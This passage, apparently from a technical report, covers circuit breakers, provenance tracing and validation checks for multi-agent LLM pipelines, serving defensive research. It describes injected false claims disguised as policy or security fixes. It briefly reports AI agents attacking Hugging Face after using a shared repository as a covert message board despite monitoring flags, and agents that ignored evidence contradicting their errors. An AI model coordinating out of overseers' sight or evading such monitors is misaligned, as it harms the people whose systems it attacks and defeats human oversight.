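Some errors should start in the Analyst's and Writer's outputs, so that the early gate doesn't check all of them. The scoring should cover everything derived from a false figure as well as the figure itself. If a late check with access to the filing removes both the $71.2 billion and the 8.3% rise as reliably as an early one, the power to correct probably explains most of the original result. If it corrects the $71.2 billion but not the rise or the supply-chain story, placement matters even when the false figure's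 survival rate is the same under both checks.

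## What should trip a circuit breaker, and what should it stop?

A circuit breaker needs only a sign that something is wrong, not the correct value that a check would need to fix the error, so it can protect a pipeline that has no way to repair its own mistakes. The pipeline's owner has to choose a signal to monitor, a threshold, and how much of the pipeline to stop. These choices depend on each other, because many more false alarms are acceptable when a breaker holds back one claim than when it shuts down the whole pipeline.

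### The pattern in ordinary software

Software engineers use circuit breakers to keep one program's failure from disabling the programs that depend on it. Suppose a shop's website calls a payment service for every order. While the breaker between them is closed, calls go through, as current does in a closed electrical circuit. The breaker counts timeouts and error codes, and if, say, five of the last ten calls fail, it opens and rejects new calls immediately. Customers get an error message instead of a long wait, and the payment service has a chance to recover. After perhaps 30 seconds, the breaker becomes half-open and lets a few trial calls through. It closes if they succeed and opens again if they fail.

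A breaker that counts failures works badly for false content because the call that delivers it succeeds. In Singh and Pawar's Boeing example, the Researcher returns the false figure of $71.2 billion in well-formed text without an error code. The breaker would record no failure and stay closed while the Analyst, Writer and Reviewer built on the figure.

The half-open state has the same weakness, since a trial call succeeds even when the database holds an outdated figure. A useful trial call would request a figure whose correct value is known, such as a cost that a person has checked against a filing. Even then, one right answer wouldn't show that the rest of the database is accurate.

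### Signals that could catch false content

| Trigger | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch with a source | A cost differs from the filing by more than 2% | Errors in the source, and claims that no source covers |
| Conflict between agents | One agent plans for Lisbon and another for Barcelona | Errors that every agent inherited |
| Missing provenance | A claim has no recorded source or calculation behind it | A misread figure with a genuine citation |
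| Budget limit | A run makes too many calls or costs too much | False claims that cost no more than true ones |
| Scope limit | An agent attempts an action outside its permissions | Wrong actions that the agent is allowed to take |

A mismatch with a source is the most direct evidence of a false claim, so it is the best trigger wherever the pipeline still has the source. Conflict between agents is a good substitute if the agents have separate information. In Rodrigues's travel-planning experiment, where the other agents nearly always reported the wrong destination as a teammate's claim, a conflict trigger would probably have fired almost every time. It would not have fired in the Boeing pipeline, where every agent worked from the same wrong number. A conflict doesn't show which agent is right, so the breaker should hold the disputed booking until the dispute is resolved.

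Missing provenance is harder to use as a trigger. Much of what an Analyst writes is true but appears in no document, because the Analyst calculated it. Unless the pipeline records those calculations, the trigger will fire constantly.

Budget and scope limits are easy to check and catch runaway loops and overreach, but they don't test whether agents' claims are true. Microsoft's TokenOps software, which controls what agents spend, first tries to keep a run going by switching to a cheaper model, shortening a prompt or fixing a loop. It halts the run only as a last resort, because halting a legitimate run is itself an outage. It then refuses every later call in the run until an operator resumes it. AWS similarly recommends slowing agents down as they approach their budget, with automatic cut-offs for reasoning loops. Microsoft's separate documentation on kill switches describes breakers that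 trip on anomalous behaviour, as well as controls on how agents gain extra permissions.

Cascading failures are entry ASI08 in a list of ten security risks for AI agents that OWASP (2025), a software-security non-profit, published in December 2025. OWASP's announcement describes false signals that pass through automated pipelines and do more damage as they spread. Two security companies have summarised the remedies. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08* lists isolation boundaries, zero-trust design (in which no agent trusts another by default), credentials issued only when needed, tamper-evident logs, and circuit breakers between the agent that plans and the agent that acts. Aikido also lists isolation and circuit breakers, and adds rate limits and testing of multi-step plans before deployment.

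A breaker is well placed between planning and acting, because it can stop a wrong order before anything irreversible happens. The owner still has to decide what counts as a suspicious plan and how suspicious a plan must be to trip the breaker.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a breaker checks each of a pipeline's ten handoffs and raises a false alarm on 2% of the clean ones. If the false alarms are independent, a clean run gets through all ten with probability 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.82, so the breaker halts about 18% of clean runs.

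In practice, false alarms probably won't be independent. A correct but unusual figure may trip the breaker at every handoff it crosses, which would concentrate the false alarms in fewer runs. At the same 2% rate, the breaker could halt anywhere from 2% of clean runs, if every run that trips it once would trip it at every handoff, to 20%, if no run would trip it more than once.

Suppose that 1% of handoffs carry an error, and that the breaker catches 75% of those and raises a false alarm on 2% of the rest. Out of 10,000 handoffs, it catches 75 of the 100 with errors and raises 198 false alarms on the other 9,900. Only 75 of the 273 alarms, or about 27%, are true. If one handoff in a thousand carries an error, fewer than 4% of alarms are true at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

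Propagation experiments can hide this problem because they inject so many errors. If half the handoffs carry an injected error, 97% of the same breaker's alarms will be true. To estimate what share of alarms will be true in real use, an owner therefore needs both the detection and false-alarm rates from the experiment and an estimate of how often errors occur in real use.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but usually misses more errors. In the table below, 1% of handoffs carry an error, and the first two columns contain invented values to illustrate the trade-off.

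| False alarms per clean handoff | Errors caught | Clean ten-handoff runs halted | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 75% | 18% | 27% |
| 0.5% | 60% | 5% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 40% | 1% | 80% |

The right row depends on what the pipeline does. Let *p* be the share of alarms that are true, *H* the harm that a halt prevents when the alarm is true, and *C* the cost of halting a healthy run. Halting on every alarm is worthwhile on average if

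*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

With 75 true alarms for every 198 false ones, *H* has to be more than about 2.6 times *C* (198/75). A pipeline that sends large payments could easily meet this condition even though most of its alarms are false, but one that drafts reports for a person to check probably wouldn't.

The owner can also reduce *C* by stopping only part of the run. If a halt destroys the whole run, a 2% false-alarm rate loses 18% of clean work. If each alarm pauses only a fifth of the run, the loss is about 4%. This makes a sensitive threshold much more practical, provided the breaker pauses the part that contains the error.

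Setting the threshold also requires care. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) simulated 17 agents at a financial institution and monitored their written reasoning for drift from an approved pattern. When they set the threshold by a common method, comparing two halves of a calibration sample, the monitor raised a warning for roughly 90% of the healthy agents in the highest-risk tier. The sample size used to set the threshold caused these false warnings. When they instead calibrated with the same calculation the monitor performs in operation, all the healthy agents stayed within bounds and the monitor still flagged every agent that had drifted.

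### Stopping a claim instead of the pipeline

Xie and colleagues built a defence that stops very little at a time. Their genealogy layer sits between the agents, intercepts each message and splits it into claims that can be checked separately. It records where each claim came from and which other claims support or contradict it. They aim to reduce the transmission probability in their model of spread without changing which agents communicate with each other.

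Take the Writer's statement that Boeing's costs rose 8.3% to $71.2 billion because of supply-chain disruption. The layer would split this into a claim about the level of costs, a claim about the rise and a claim about its cause. It would then compare each claim with those it had already confirmed:

- A claim that follows from the confirmed claims is green, and the layer passes it on.
- A claim that contradicts them is red, and the layer blocks it.
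- A claim that they neither support nor contradict is yellow, and the layer's treatment of it depends on its setting.

Speed, the setting with the least overhead, tags yellow claims as uncertain and forwards them. Balanced checks yellow claims against outside evidence when they come from influential agents, such as those that combine other agents' work. Strict checks every yellow claim. An unverified claim never enters the confirmed record, however often agents repeat it.

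If a message contains a red claim, the layer returns the message to its sender with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite it. After a fixed number of failed rewrites, a circuit breaker ends the exchange. It drops the red claims, forwards any yellow ones with a high-risk tag, and lets the pipeline continue.

The main danger is that a false claim gets a green label. The layer would treat it as confirmed, and later repetitions of it would agree with the record. A small language model assigns the labels by checking whether one statement follows from another, so the defence depends on how rarely that model accepts an unsupported claim.

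Xie and colleagues tested the layer in three frameworks, MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph. They injected false claims that were stated plainly, disguised as company policy, or disguised as an urgent security fix. They compared the layer with self-reflection, in which each agent reviews its own output before sending it, and with two existing kinds of guard. AGrail checks whole messages, and a control-flow guard checks whether one agent may hand work to another. The table gives averages over the three frameworks and three kinds of injection.

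| Defence | Final output free of the false claim | Output both usable and free of it | Tokens per usable, clean output | Seconds per usable, clean output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |
| Genealogy layer, Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Genealogy layer, Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
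| Genealogy layer, Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

The second and third columns show why a breaker needs two scores, one for stopping the error and one for letting the team finish its work. AGrail kept the false claim out of 79% of final outputs, but usually by preventing the team from producing anything usable. The genealogy layer blocked individual claims, which let the rest of the work continue.

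The paper's abstract gives a protection rate of at least 89% of runs. That is the average for the Speed setting, and some results were much lower. In LangGraph, Speed kept out only 58.3% of the claims disguised as company policy. Each of the three settings kept out 76.7% of those disguised as security fixes, so the extra verification made no difference there.

The averages also include plain claims, which teams often resist without a special defence. For disguised claims alone, Speed's average falls to about 86% and self-reflection's falls to 6%, so the layer's advantage is largest for the claims that are hardest to resist. Speed provides most of that advantage and uses the fewest tokens. Strict uses 2.7 times as many to protect about 5% more runs, so it is worth considering mainly when a single surviving error would be very damaging.

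Every condition in this comparison contained an injected claim. Runs with no injection would show how often the layer sends back true claims and how much of its overhead remains in normal use.

Xie and colleagues also removed parts of the Strict version to see which ones mattered. Without the splitting step, the share of clean outputs fell to 40.0%, and without screening and verification, it fell to 14.4%. Screening without blocking or rollback barely helped. It left 3.1% of outputs clean, compared with 2.2% with no defence, and used nearly five times as many tokens. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *AIRLOCK*, describe a real case in which flagging did not immediately stop a run. Before agents at OpenAI attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, monitoring had flagged an earlier group that was using a shared software repository as a message board, but the run initially continued.

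### When the alarm comes late

The genealogy layer is meant to catch a claim before another agent reads it. If an alarm comes later, blocking the original message isn't enough, because other agents have already used it. In a test by Xie and colleagues, a team of agents had accumulated an average of 1.0 rounds of polluted context when the researchers intervened at step 2, and 3.9 rounds at step 6.

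Zhan and colleagues designed Airlock for this situation. Starting from an alarm, it identifies which agents the error has reached and which actions to stop. It uses a provenance graph, which records every piece of work and its inputs. One link runs from a schedule to the agent that read it, and another from that agent to whatever it produced. Links also connect successive turns of the same conversation, because an error can persist in an agent's memory.

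When an alarm identifies a faulty output, Airlock follows the links forward. It marks a piece of work as tainted if the agent doing it read the faulty output, or anything else tainted, after the taint arrived. An agent that read yesterday's correct version of a file stays clean even if another agent has since corrupted it. If the alarm identifies only a symptom, such as a wrong lamp command, Airlock first traces the links backward to a short list of possible causes.

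Taint measures exposure to an error rather than adoption of it. Unless an agent declares which inputs it used, Airlock counts everything the agent received as used. An agent that read the false figure and rejected it still counts as tainted, so the number of tainted tasks can be much higher than reach. This is reasonable for a breaker, which would otherwise have to judge in a fraction of a second whether an agent believed what it read, but it means the breaker will pause some agents that handled the error correctly.

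### The smart-home test

Zhan and colleagues tested Airlock on a simplified smart home with three agents. A planner wrote a device schedule once, at the start. An assistant read the schedule, answered users' questions and sometimes switched a desk lamp on or off. An automation agent controlled two other devices every five seconds and never read the schedule. Fixed programs replaced the language models so that every run followed the same plan.

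The experimenters corrupted one entry in the schedule and triggered an alarm either before the assistant had read the entry or 15 seconds after it began serving users. When the late alarm went off, 15 of the 81 tasks were tainted and 7 wrong lamp commands had gone out. Another 13 were still to come, the first of them 7.6 seconds later.

| What the breaker stops | Wrong lamp commands after an early alarm | Wrong lamp commands after a late alarm | Correct answers after an early alarm | Automation commands after a late alarm |
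|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 13 | 0 | 10 |
| The faulty schedule | 0 | 13 | 45 | 10 |
| The planner's future messages | 17 | 11 | 0 | 10 |
| The planner's whole team, including the assistant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| All device commands | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tainted work (Airlock's full quarantine) | 0 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| The cheapest set of links to the lamp (Airlock's minimum cut) | 0 | 0 | 9 | 10 |

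Withdrawing the schedule was the best response to an early alarm, preventing every wrong command and keeping all 45 answers correct. Airlock averaged 9 correct answers because it blocked the schedule in time in only one of five runs. Withdrawing the schedule after the late alarm achieved nothing, because the assistant already had the bad entry in its memory and all 13 wrong commands went out.

Stopping the whole team protected the lamp but ended the assistant's service. Blocking all device commands also stopped the automation agent, which had never read the schedule. Airlock's two responses blocked every wrong command after the alarm and let the automation agent continue, but neither could undo the 7 commands already sent.

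No response to the late alarm left the assistant giving correct answers. Full quarantine silenced it, while the minimum cut took away its control of the lamp but let it give an average of 32.6 answers based on the bad schedule. Zhan and colleagues had classed lamp commands as protected and replies as unprotected, so these answers counted as keeping the service running, though a user who asked about the schedule might have preferred no answer.

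### How much to cut

Full quarantine pauses every tainted piece of work and holds back everything it has produced. The minimum cut looks for a less disruptive set of stops. Airlock draws a map of the work in progress, the actions that work could take next and the switches that could prevent each action. Every switch *a* has a cost *c*(*a*), an estimate of the healthy work it would interrupt. Airlock then chooses the set of switches *C* that minimises

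Σ<sub>a∈C</sub> *c*(*a*),

on the condition that no path remains from tainted work to a protected action.

In a hypothetical example, one tainted agent can command a lamp. Pausing the agent causes 10 units of disruption, withdrawing its permission to use the lamp causes 1, and blocking all commands to the lamp causes 4 because healthy agents use it too. Withdrawing the permission is the least disruptive option. If five tainted agents can command the lamp, withdrawing all five permissions causes 5 units of disruption, so blocking all commands to the lamp is less disruptive.

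Finding the optimal set of switches can be very slow because one switch may cut many unrelated links. But Airlock's switches usually nest. For example, pausing a task blocks everything that withdrawing its permissions would block. When switches nest, the problem reduces to a standard maximum-flow calculation, which a computer can solve quickly.

A switch helps only if it takes effect before the action it is meant to prevent. Airlock therefore counts a switch only if

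*t*<sub>now</sub> + β + *L* < *d*,

where *d* is the earliest time at which the action could happen, *L* is the expected delay in reaching the switch and β is an allowance for planning. With the default values of 400 milliseconds for *L* and 50 for β, Airlock won't rely on a switch to prevent an action that could happen within 450 milliseconds. In a test with a four-second delay on control commands, a version that ignored these deadlines let a wrong action through in 1 of 12 runs. The full version let none through.

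Agents keep working while Airlock makes this calculation, so it first places temporary holds where needed. Once every computer involved has confirmed its stops and the central record has caught up, Airlock releases the holds it doesn't need. Zhan and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no tainted work can carry out a protected action after that point. In the main tests, Airlock reached that point after a median of 0.18 seconds. Wrong actions were possible in principle during that interval, but none occurred.

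### Results beyond the lamp

Zhan and colleagues made the same comparison on 54 runs of larger workflows, in which seven agents worked on three sites. The right-hand column gives the median share of healthy work that finished without being redone.

| What the breaker stops | Runs with no wrong protected action after the alarm | Healthy work kept |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty agent's direct outputs | 3 of 54 | 100% |
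| The faulty agent's future messages | 12 of 54 | 100% |
| The faulty agent's team | 15 of 54 | 99% |
| All protected actions | 54 of 54 | 65% |
| All tasks downstream in the plan | 54 of 54 | 38% |
| Tainted work (full quarantine) | 54 of 54 | 83% |
| The cheapest set of links (minimum cut) | 54 of 54 | 100% |

Stopping every agent downstream of the failure is the obvious precaution if the owner has a map of the pipeline but no record of what each agent read. Narayanan and Nagaraj use this rule. In their simulation, one agent's failure blocked the 6 agents that depended on it, directly or indirectly, and left the other 10 running. The comparison by Zhan and colleagues suggests that the rule is safe but wasteful, since it stops agents that could have received the error but didn't.

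Zhan and colleagues cite Xie and colleagues for the control that blocks only the faulty agent's direct outputs. With this control, 3 of 54 runs were clean, but those runs didn't test the genealogy layer, which screens every agent's messages and could catch the claim again when a later agent repeats it.

The stop functions built into existing software had similar problems. With A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, cancelling the faulty agent prevented later wrong actions in only 12 of 42 runs, while cancelling everything prevented them all but kept no healthy work. LangGraph can restart a run from a checkpoint saved before the fault. This prevented later wrong actions in all 18 runs, but only 16% of the healthy work was kept without being repeated. The reruns also repeated 25 external actions, which would be a serious problem if those actions were payments.

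Most of Airlock's advantage over these controls seems to come from tracing the error rather than from finding the minimum cut. In ordinary workflows and under moderate spread, the minimum cut kept only 4.3 percentage points more healthy work than full quarantine, which could be due to chance, and needed about twice as many control messages. Full quarantine is therefore the sensible place to start for most pipelines. The minimum cut had a clear advantage only when tainted agents kept launching new tasks and spreading the fault as fast as the test allowed. In that case it kept all of the healthy work, compared with 54% under full quarantine.

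In a further test with language models and real lamps, a group of agents prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar, and the experimenters corrupted one booking. Across six combinations of models, the agent that read the false booking adopted it in every run with an injected error. Both versions of Airlock prevented every wrong protected action after the alarm.

When the false booking entered through the main planner, full quarantine left all six user questions unanswered. Under the minimum cut, the assistant answered five of the six correctly, because only one concerned the affected room. All six answers came from a tainted agent, so counting tainted answers overstated the damage. In the simpler smart home, however, every answer from the tainted assistant was wrong. So whether a tainted agent should keep answering questions depends on how much of its work relies on the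 error, which the provenance graph doesn't record.

### What these results assume

The results depend on a correct alarm, because in the main comparisons the experimenters triggered it themselves and told Airlock exactly where the fault began. Airlock's own detectors caught 35 of 36 faults in which an agent exceeded its permissions or time limits. But an agent can report a false figure without exceeding either, so a pipeline would need a separate check to raise the alarm for that error.

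A false alarm would also stop more healthy work than these results suggest. Full quarantine kept 83% of healthy work in runs where the tainted work was bad. If the flagged output is correct, all the work that the trace pauses is healthy, and the trace will pause many agents if many have read that output. The owner therefore needs to know how often the detector wrongly flags widely read outputs, as well as its average false-alarm rate.

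Airlock also requires every transfer of information, including messages, file reads and device commands, to pass through its software. If one agent posts a figure on an outside web page and another reads it there unrecorded, the trace won't include the second agent. Zhan and colleagues also assume that the agents don't adapt their behaviour to evade the system and that the record-keeping software is trustworthy.

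The Airlock prototype handles about ten agents on three computers. With 63 agents, its central record fell between 52 and 91 seconds behind, and only 1 of 22 runs avoided a wrong action after the alarm. Airlock did not report the fault as contained in any of those runs, so an operator would at least have known that the danger remained.

### How to test a breaker

A circuit breaker can fail because its detector misses the error, it acts too late, or it stops the wrong things. A single score for the whole system won't show which of these failures occurred. The protocol below tests the stopping mechanism first and then adds the detector.

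1. List the actions that the breaker must prevent, such as payments, deletions and messages to customers. Replace them with simulated versions that record each attempt. Also list the tasks that don't depend on the error, so that the scorer can tell healthy work from affected work.

2. Run the pipeline without the breaker, both clean and with an injected error. The faulty runs show how many wrong actions there are to prevent. If there are none, the test can't show that the breaker works.

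3. Inject the error again and trip the breaker with a scripted alarm that gives the correct origin. Do this once before any other agent has read the error and again after several have. A breaker that blocks only the original message may pass the early test and fail the late one.

4. Log when the error appears, when the alarm fires, when the breaker sends its stop commands and when each stop takes effect. Count the wrong actions in each interval. Those before the alarm show the cost of slow detection, and those between the alarm and the last stop show the cost of slow control. Wrong actions after every stop is in force mean that the breaker missed a path.

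5. Count the healthy tasks that finish without repetition, and count separately those that finish only after a rerun. Record any external action that the pipeline performs twice. Also record whether the final output is usable, because a breaker that always halts the pipeline will have a perfect safety score.

6. Replace the scripted alarm with the real detector and repeat the runs with the same errors. Any loss of protection now comes from missed, late or misdirected alarms.

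7. Run the complete system on clean tasks of normal length and count the runs in which it stops anything. If it halts none of 300 clean runs, the true rate of false halts is probably below 1%. Then trip the breaker deliberately in some clean runs, choosing outputs that few agents read and outputs that many read, to find out how much a false alarm costs.

8. Restart the pipeline after each stop and give it a task whose answer depends on the injected fact. An agent that kept the false value in its memory will use it again, even though the breaker stopped every wrong action the first time.

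## What does a result show about validation gaps?

A validation gap is a handoff or output where errors of a given kind get through, either because there is no check or because the check misses them. Pipeline owners run propagation experiments largely to find these gaps. They may want to draw any of four conclusions from the results, but the results support some much better than others.

| Conclusion | Does injecting errors support it? |
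|---|---|
| A gap exists here | Yes, and one error that passed is enough |
| This check beats that one on these errors | Yes, if both checks faced the same errors under the same conditions |
| This share of real errors escapes | Only with an assumption about how real errors compare with injected ones |
| No gap remains | Never |

### Finding a gap

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, found that a grader that caught most planted errors missed every error of one kind. The experiment used MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents carry out physician-written tasks in a simulated hospital record system. From 193 correct runs, Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies, each with one planted error, such as a tenfold dose or the wrong patient. The benchmark's own grader rejected 91% of the faulty copies. Its only misses were the 38 copies in which the agent placed an order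 without first looking up a laboratory result that it needed. The grader checks answers and submitted orders, and deleting a lookup changes neither.

One of those 38 copies would have been enough to show the gap, because the grader applies fixed rules. A check that uses a language model may catch an error on one run and miss it on the next. When Ghafouri repeated a sample of judgments by language models, 93.4% of the verdicts stayed the same. A single miss by such a check shows that an error can pass, but several runs are needed to show that the error usually passes.

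Natural errors also got through this gap. Ghafouri applied a stricter rule-based checker to 587 unmodified runs that the grader had accepted. The checker flagged 9 runs, in which the agent was right to place no order but had never looked up the result that justified the decision.

Even this simplest conclusion depends on a log that confirms the error arrived and on scoring that distinguishes adopting the error from only mentioning it, as Rodrigues's withdrawn contamination claim showed.

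Injection can also reveal that a check isn't running. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes eight weeks of failures in a personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs, 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automatic checks. Whenever the developers added a check, they deliberately broke the rule it was meant to enforce and confirmed that the check failed. One check passed anyway. The software that ran the checks read their code from one field of a configuration file, but 67 checks had their code in a different field. These checks had been running an empty program, and passing, for months.

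This would have been hard to find in logs, because a check that never examines anything leaves the same record as a check that finds nothing wrong. The study covers one system, and an AI model helped build it, investigate the failures and write the paper. These limitations would seriously weaken an estimate of how common such failures are, but they matter much less for showing that one happened.

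### Comparing two checks

A fair comparison gives each check the same errors and evidence. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) compared a rule-based program and two language-model judges this way, and one of the judges could use a calculator. The program detected all 553 planted faults, while the judge without a calculator detected 61.8% and the one with a calculator detected 57.7%. Missing evidence can't explain the judges' lower detection rates, because all three checks received the same records.

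The difference between the two judges is less clear. The calculator-assisted judge failed to finish 53 assessments, compared with 6 for the other. On the cases both completed, the calculator-assisted judge found slightly more faults, 318 of 484 compared with 307. An owner choosing between them needs to know whether the unfinished assessments come from a fixable software problem.

The comparison also has to include correct work, since a judge that flags everything detects every error. Ghafouri therefore paired each faulty copy with the correct run it came from and calculated

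Δ = share of faulty copies flagged − share of matching correct runs flagged.

Judges that saw only the task and the final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs. For errors that left the answer unchanged, Δ was −0.01, so the flags carried no information about those errors. When judges saw the full record of each run, including the hospital system's responses, Δ averaged 0.75 across all errors.

Judges with a high detection rate can also flag many correct runs. The judges flagged an average of 95% of the copies with a skipped lookup, but Δ for that kind of error was at most 0.74, so they must also have flagged at least a fifth of the matching correct runs.

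Which check catches more errors can depend on the mix of errors. A majority of Ghafouri's six judges caught 87% of all the faulty copies, while the grader caught 91%. Skipped lookups made up 9% of the copies. If they had made up more than about 13%, and each check's success on each kind of error had stayed the same, the judges would have caught more than the grader. The experimenter chose the mix, so the finding that the grader is better applies only to these errors. The grader also relies on reference answers, which a pipeline in use wouldn't have.

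The checkers' instructions also have to match. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) tested the effect of revealing in the prompt how many errors a passage contains. GPT-5.4's score for reporting the right number rose from 0.58 to 0.99, but a score based on its descriptions of the errors stayed at 0.20, so it had not become better at finding them. An experimenter who tells one checker that each report contains three false figures, and scores it by the count, will overrate that checker.

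### Why five errors in one document are not five tests

Repeated tests on the same material can make a difference look more certain than it is. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (Kwon, 2026) compared several review procedures on eight cases, running each one three times per case. One procedure found the planted defect in 22 of 24 reviews and another in 14. If each procedure's 24 reviews were independent, a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.017).

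But the three reviews of a case tended to agree. In 21 of the 32 combinations of procedure and case, they either all found the defect or all missed it. When Kwon treated each case as one observation, *p* rose to 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The better procedure had won five cases, lost none and tied three. If the two procedures were equally good, one or the other would win all five untied cases one time in sixteen. Repeating the same eight cases more times would not have solved this. Kwon estimates that the study needed 12 to 25 cases.

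Several errors in one document raise the same problem. A reviewer that notices one false figure may recheck all the others, and a reviewer without access to the source may miss them all. Song planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of work, which is 150 errors but only 30 documents. A standard correction divides the number of errors by

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*,

where *m* is the number of errors per document and *r* is the correlation between their outcomes. If *r* were 0.5, the 150 errors would provide about as much information as 50 independent ones.

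Singh and Pawar's 346 false figures came from 140 questions, about 2.5 per question, so confidence intervals that treat the figures as independent are probably too narrow. Ghafouri avoided this by resampling whole tasks, which keeps all copies made from one task together. The audit of manuscript reviewers in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) sorted its results into 145 groups, one for each planted error, because reviews of the same error are not independent either.

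### Estimating how many real errors escape

Software engineers have long used planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain in a program. In Harlan Mills's method, called error seeding, an engineer inserts known errors and then counts how many inserted and native errors the testers find. If *S* is the number of seeded errors, *s* the number of those found and *n* the number of native errors found, the estimated number of native errors is

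*N* = *n* × *S* / *s*.

Suppose the testers find 40 of 50 seeded errors (80%) and 12 native ones. If they also find 80% of the native errors, the program had 12/0.80 = 15 of them, and 3 are still in it.

The estimate would be uncertain even if seeded and native errors were equally easy to find. In that case, the number of seeded errors among all those found follows a hypergeometric distribution, which also describes drawing coloured balls from an urn without replacement (GeeksforGeeks, *Mills' Error Seeding Model*). *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) shows how to calculate correct confidence limits for Mills's method. In this example, a 95% interval runs from 12 to 22 native errors, so anywhere from none to 10 could remain.

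The assumption that both kinds are equally easy to find matters even more:

| Ease of finding native errors | Share of native errors found | Estimated native errors | Still unfound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as seeded errors | 80% | 15 | 3 |
| Half as easy | 40% | 30 | 18 |
| A quarter as easy | 20% | 60 | 48 |

The testers would report the same two counts, 40 and 12, in every row. Seeding more errors would measure the 80% more precisely, but it wouldn't show which row is right.

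A pipeline's owner who wants to use this method also has to recognise native errors, the ones that were already there, when a check finds them. Many experiments omit this step. Song's scoring program counts every finding that doesn't match a planted error as a false positive, even if it correctly identifies a native error. That makes the reviewers look less precise than they are, and it discards the count of native errors that Mills's formula needs.

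Comparing the errors found by two reviewers gives an estimate of how many both missed, without any seeding. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 12 are the same. The second reviewer found 12 of the first one's 20, or 60%, so its 15 errors are about 60% of the total, which gives an estimate of 25. Together the reviewers found 23, so about 2 remain. This assumes that they miss errors independently. Automatic checks tend to miss the same errors, so the true number is probably higher.

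A more direct method is to have people check a random sample of finished reports against their sources. If they find an error in 6 of 200 reports, about 3% of all reports contain an error that a careful person would notice, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 6%. This is slow, but it measures errors that occur in real use, and it is the best way to check whether an estimate from injected errors is roughly right.

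### How injected errors differ from real ones

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, found that language models can recognise injected errors far more often than natural ones, even when the two look alike. They inserted errors into correct solutions to multiplication and Sudoku problems and trained small models to recognise and correct them. They then gave the trained models partial solutions that ended with an error. Some of these errors came from the injector used in training, and others were natural errors made by a version of the model trained only on correct solutions.

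| Model and task | Injected errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

On multiplication, the injected errors were realistic. For each of 100 natural errors made by gemma-3, the researchers generated 10,000 injected errors at the same step, and in 99 cases at least one was identical to the natural error. The difference between injected and natural errors seems to lie in where they occur. An injector can put a mistake anywhere, including in steps the model would easily have got right. The model's own mistakes occur at steps that are difficult for it, so it may also have difficulty detecting them.

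If the ratio for gemma-3, 20 to 83, applied to the seeding example, the program would contain about 62 native errors, of which 50 would remain. The ratio for a real pipeline could be very different, since the models tested had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and checked steps much like their own. But the result still matters to an owner who uses the same model as both writer and reviewer.

Natural errors can also be easier to find than injected ones. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) is a benchmark of false citations, some made by altering genuine citations and others invented ones collected from published papers. The collected citations usually had several faults, while the altered ones rarely had more than one. A citation with the wrong title, authors and conference gives a checker more chances to detect a problem, so a test with altered citations could make the checker look worse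 than it would be in use.

The kinds of error that occur naturally may also differ from the ones an experimenter plants. *trajectory-judge* (2026) planted six kinds of fault in equal numbers, then let a language model run the same agent 60 times without planted faults. Its rules identified a fault in 13 runs, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The rules could not detect two of the six kinds, so those may also have occurred. A judge that examined each step missed 7 of the 13. In all 7, the agent looked up the order and then answered as if it had solved the problem, a form of early stopping that the injector never produced.

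### What 95 failed runs add

Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs in which no one had planted the errors, which allows a broader comparison. The error behind each failure entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, so injecting errors near the start of a pipeline is realistic. The median distance from the error's origin to the visible failure was five hops, but Wang and colleagues count a hop each time an agent reuses the false information, so five hops may involve fewer than five handoffs.

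The errors were less like those planted in most propagation experiments. In 42% of the runs, the original error was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In 26%, an agent made up a fact or a result, and in 11% it misread or ignored something it had observed. Planting false figures tests for the last two kinds of error but gives little evidence about wrong decisions, the largest group. A second, independent fault also contributed to the failure in 34 runs, whereas most experiments plant one error at a time.

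The agents also had more evidence against their errors than many experiments provide. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only 7. In 41 runs, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in another 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. About a third of the runs had a flag, but no response fully removed the error. The Boeing pipeline, where the Reviewer never sees the filing, therefore represents only a minority of these failures. An experiment that also gives later agents the evidence would show whether they use it.

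These figures come only from failed runs, which the language model Claude annotated. Wang and colleagues have no measure of how well Claude agrees with human annotators on the same questions. In 88 runs, they could compare the step Claude chose as the error's origin with an existing human label for the step that decided the failure. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of these runs. Some disagreement is expected, because an error can enter a plan well before the step that makes failure certain.

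### Why finding no escapes doesn't show that no gap remains

Suppose an experimenter injects one error into each of 60 independent runs and the checks catch all 60. If the true escape rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>60</sup>. Setting that equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/60</sup> ≈ 0.049.

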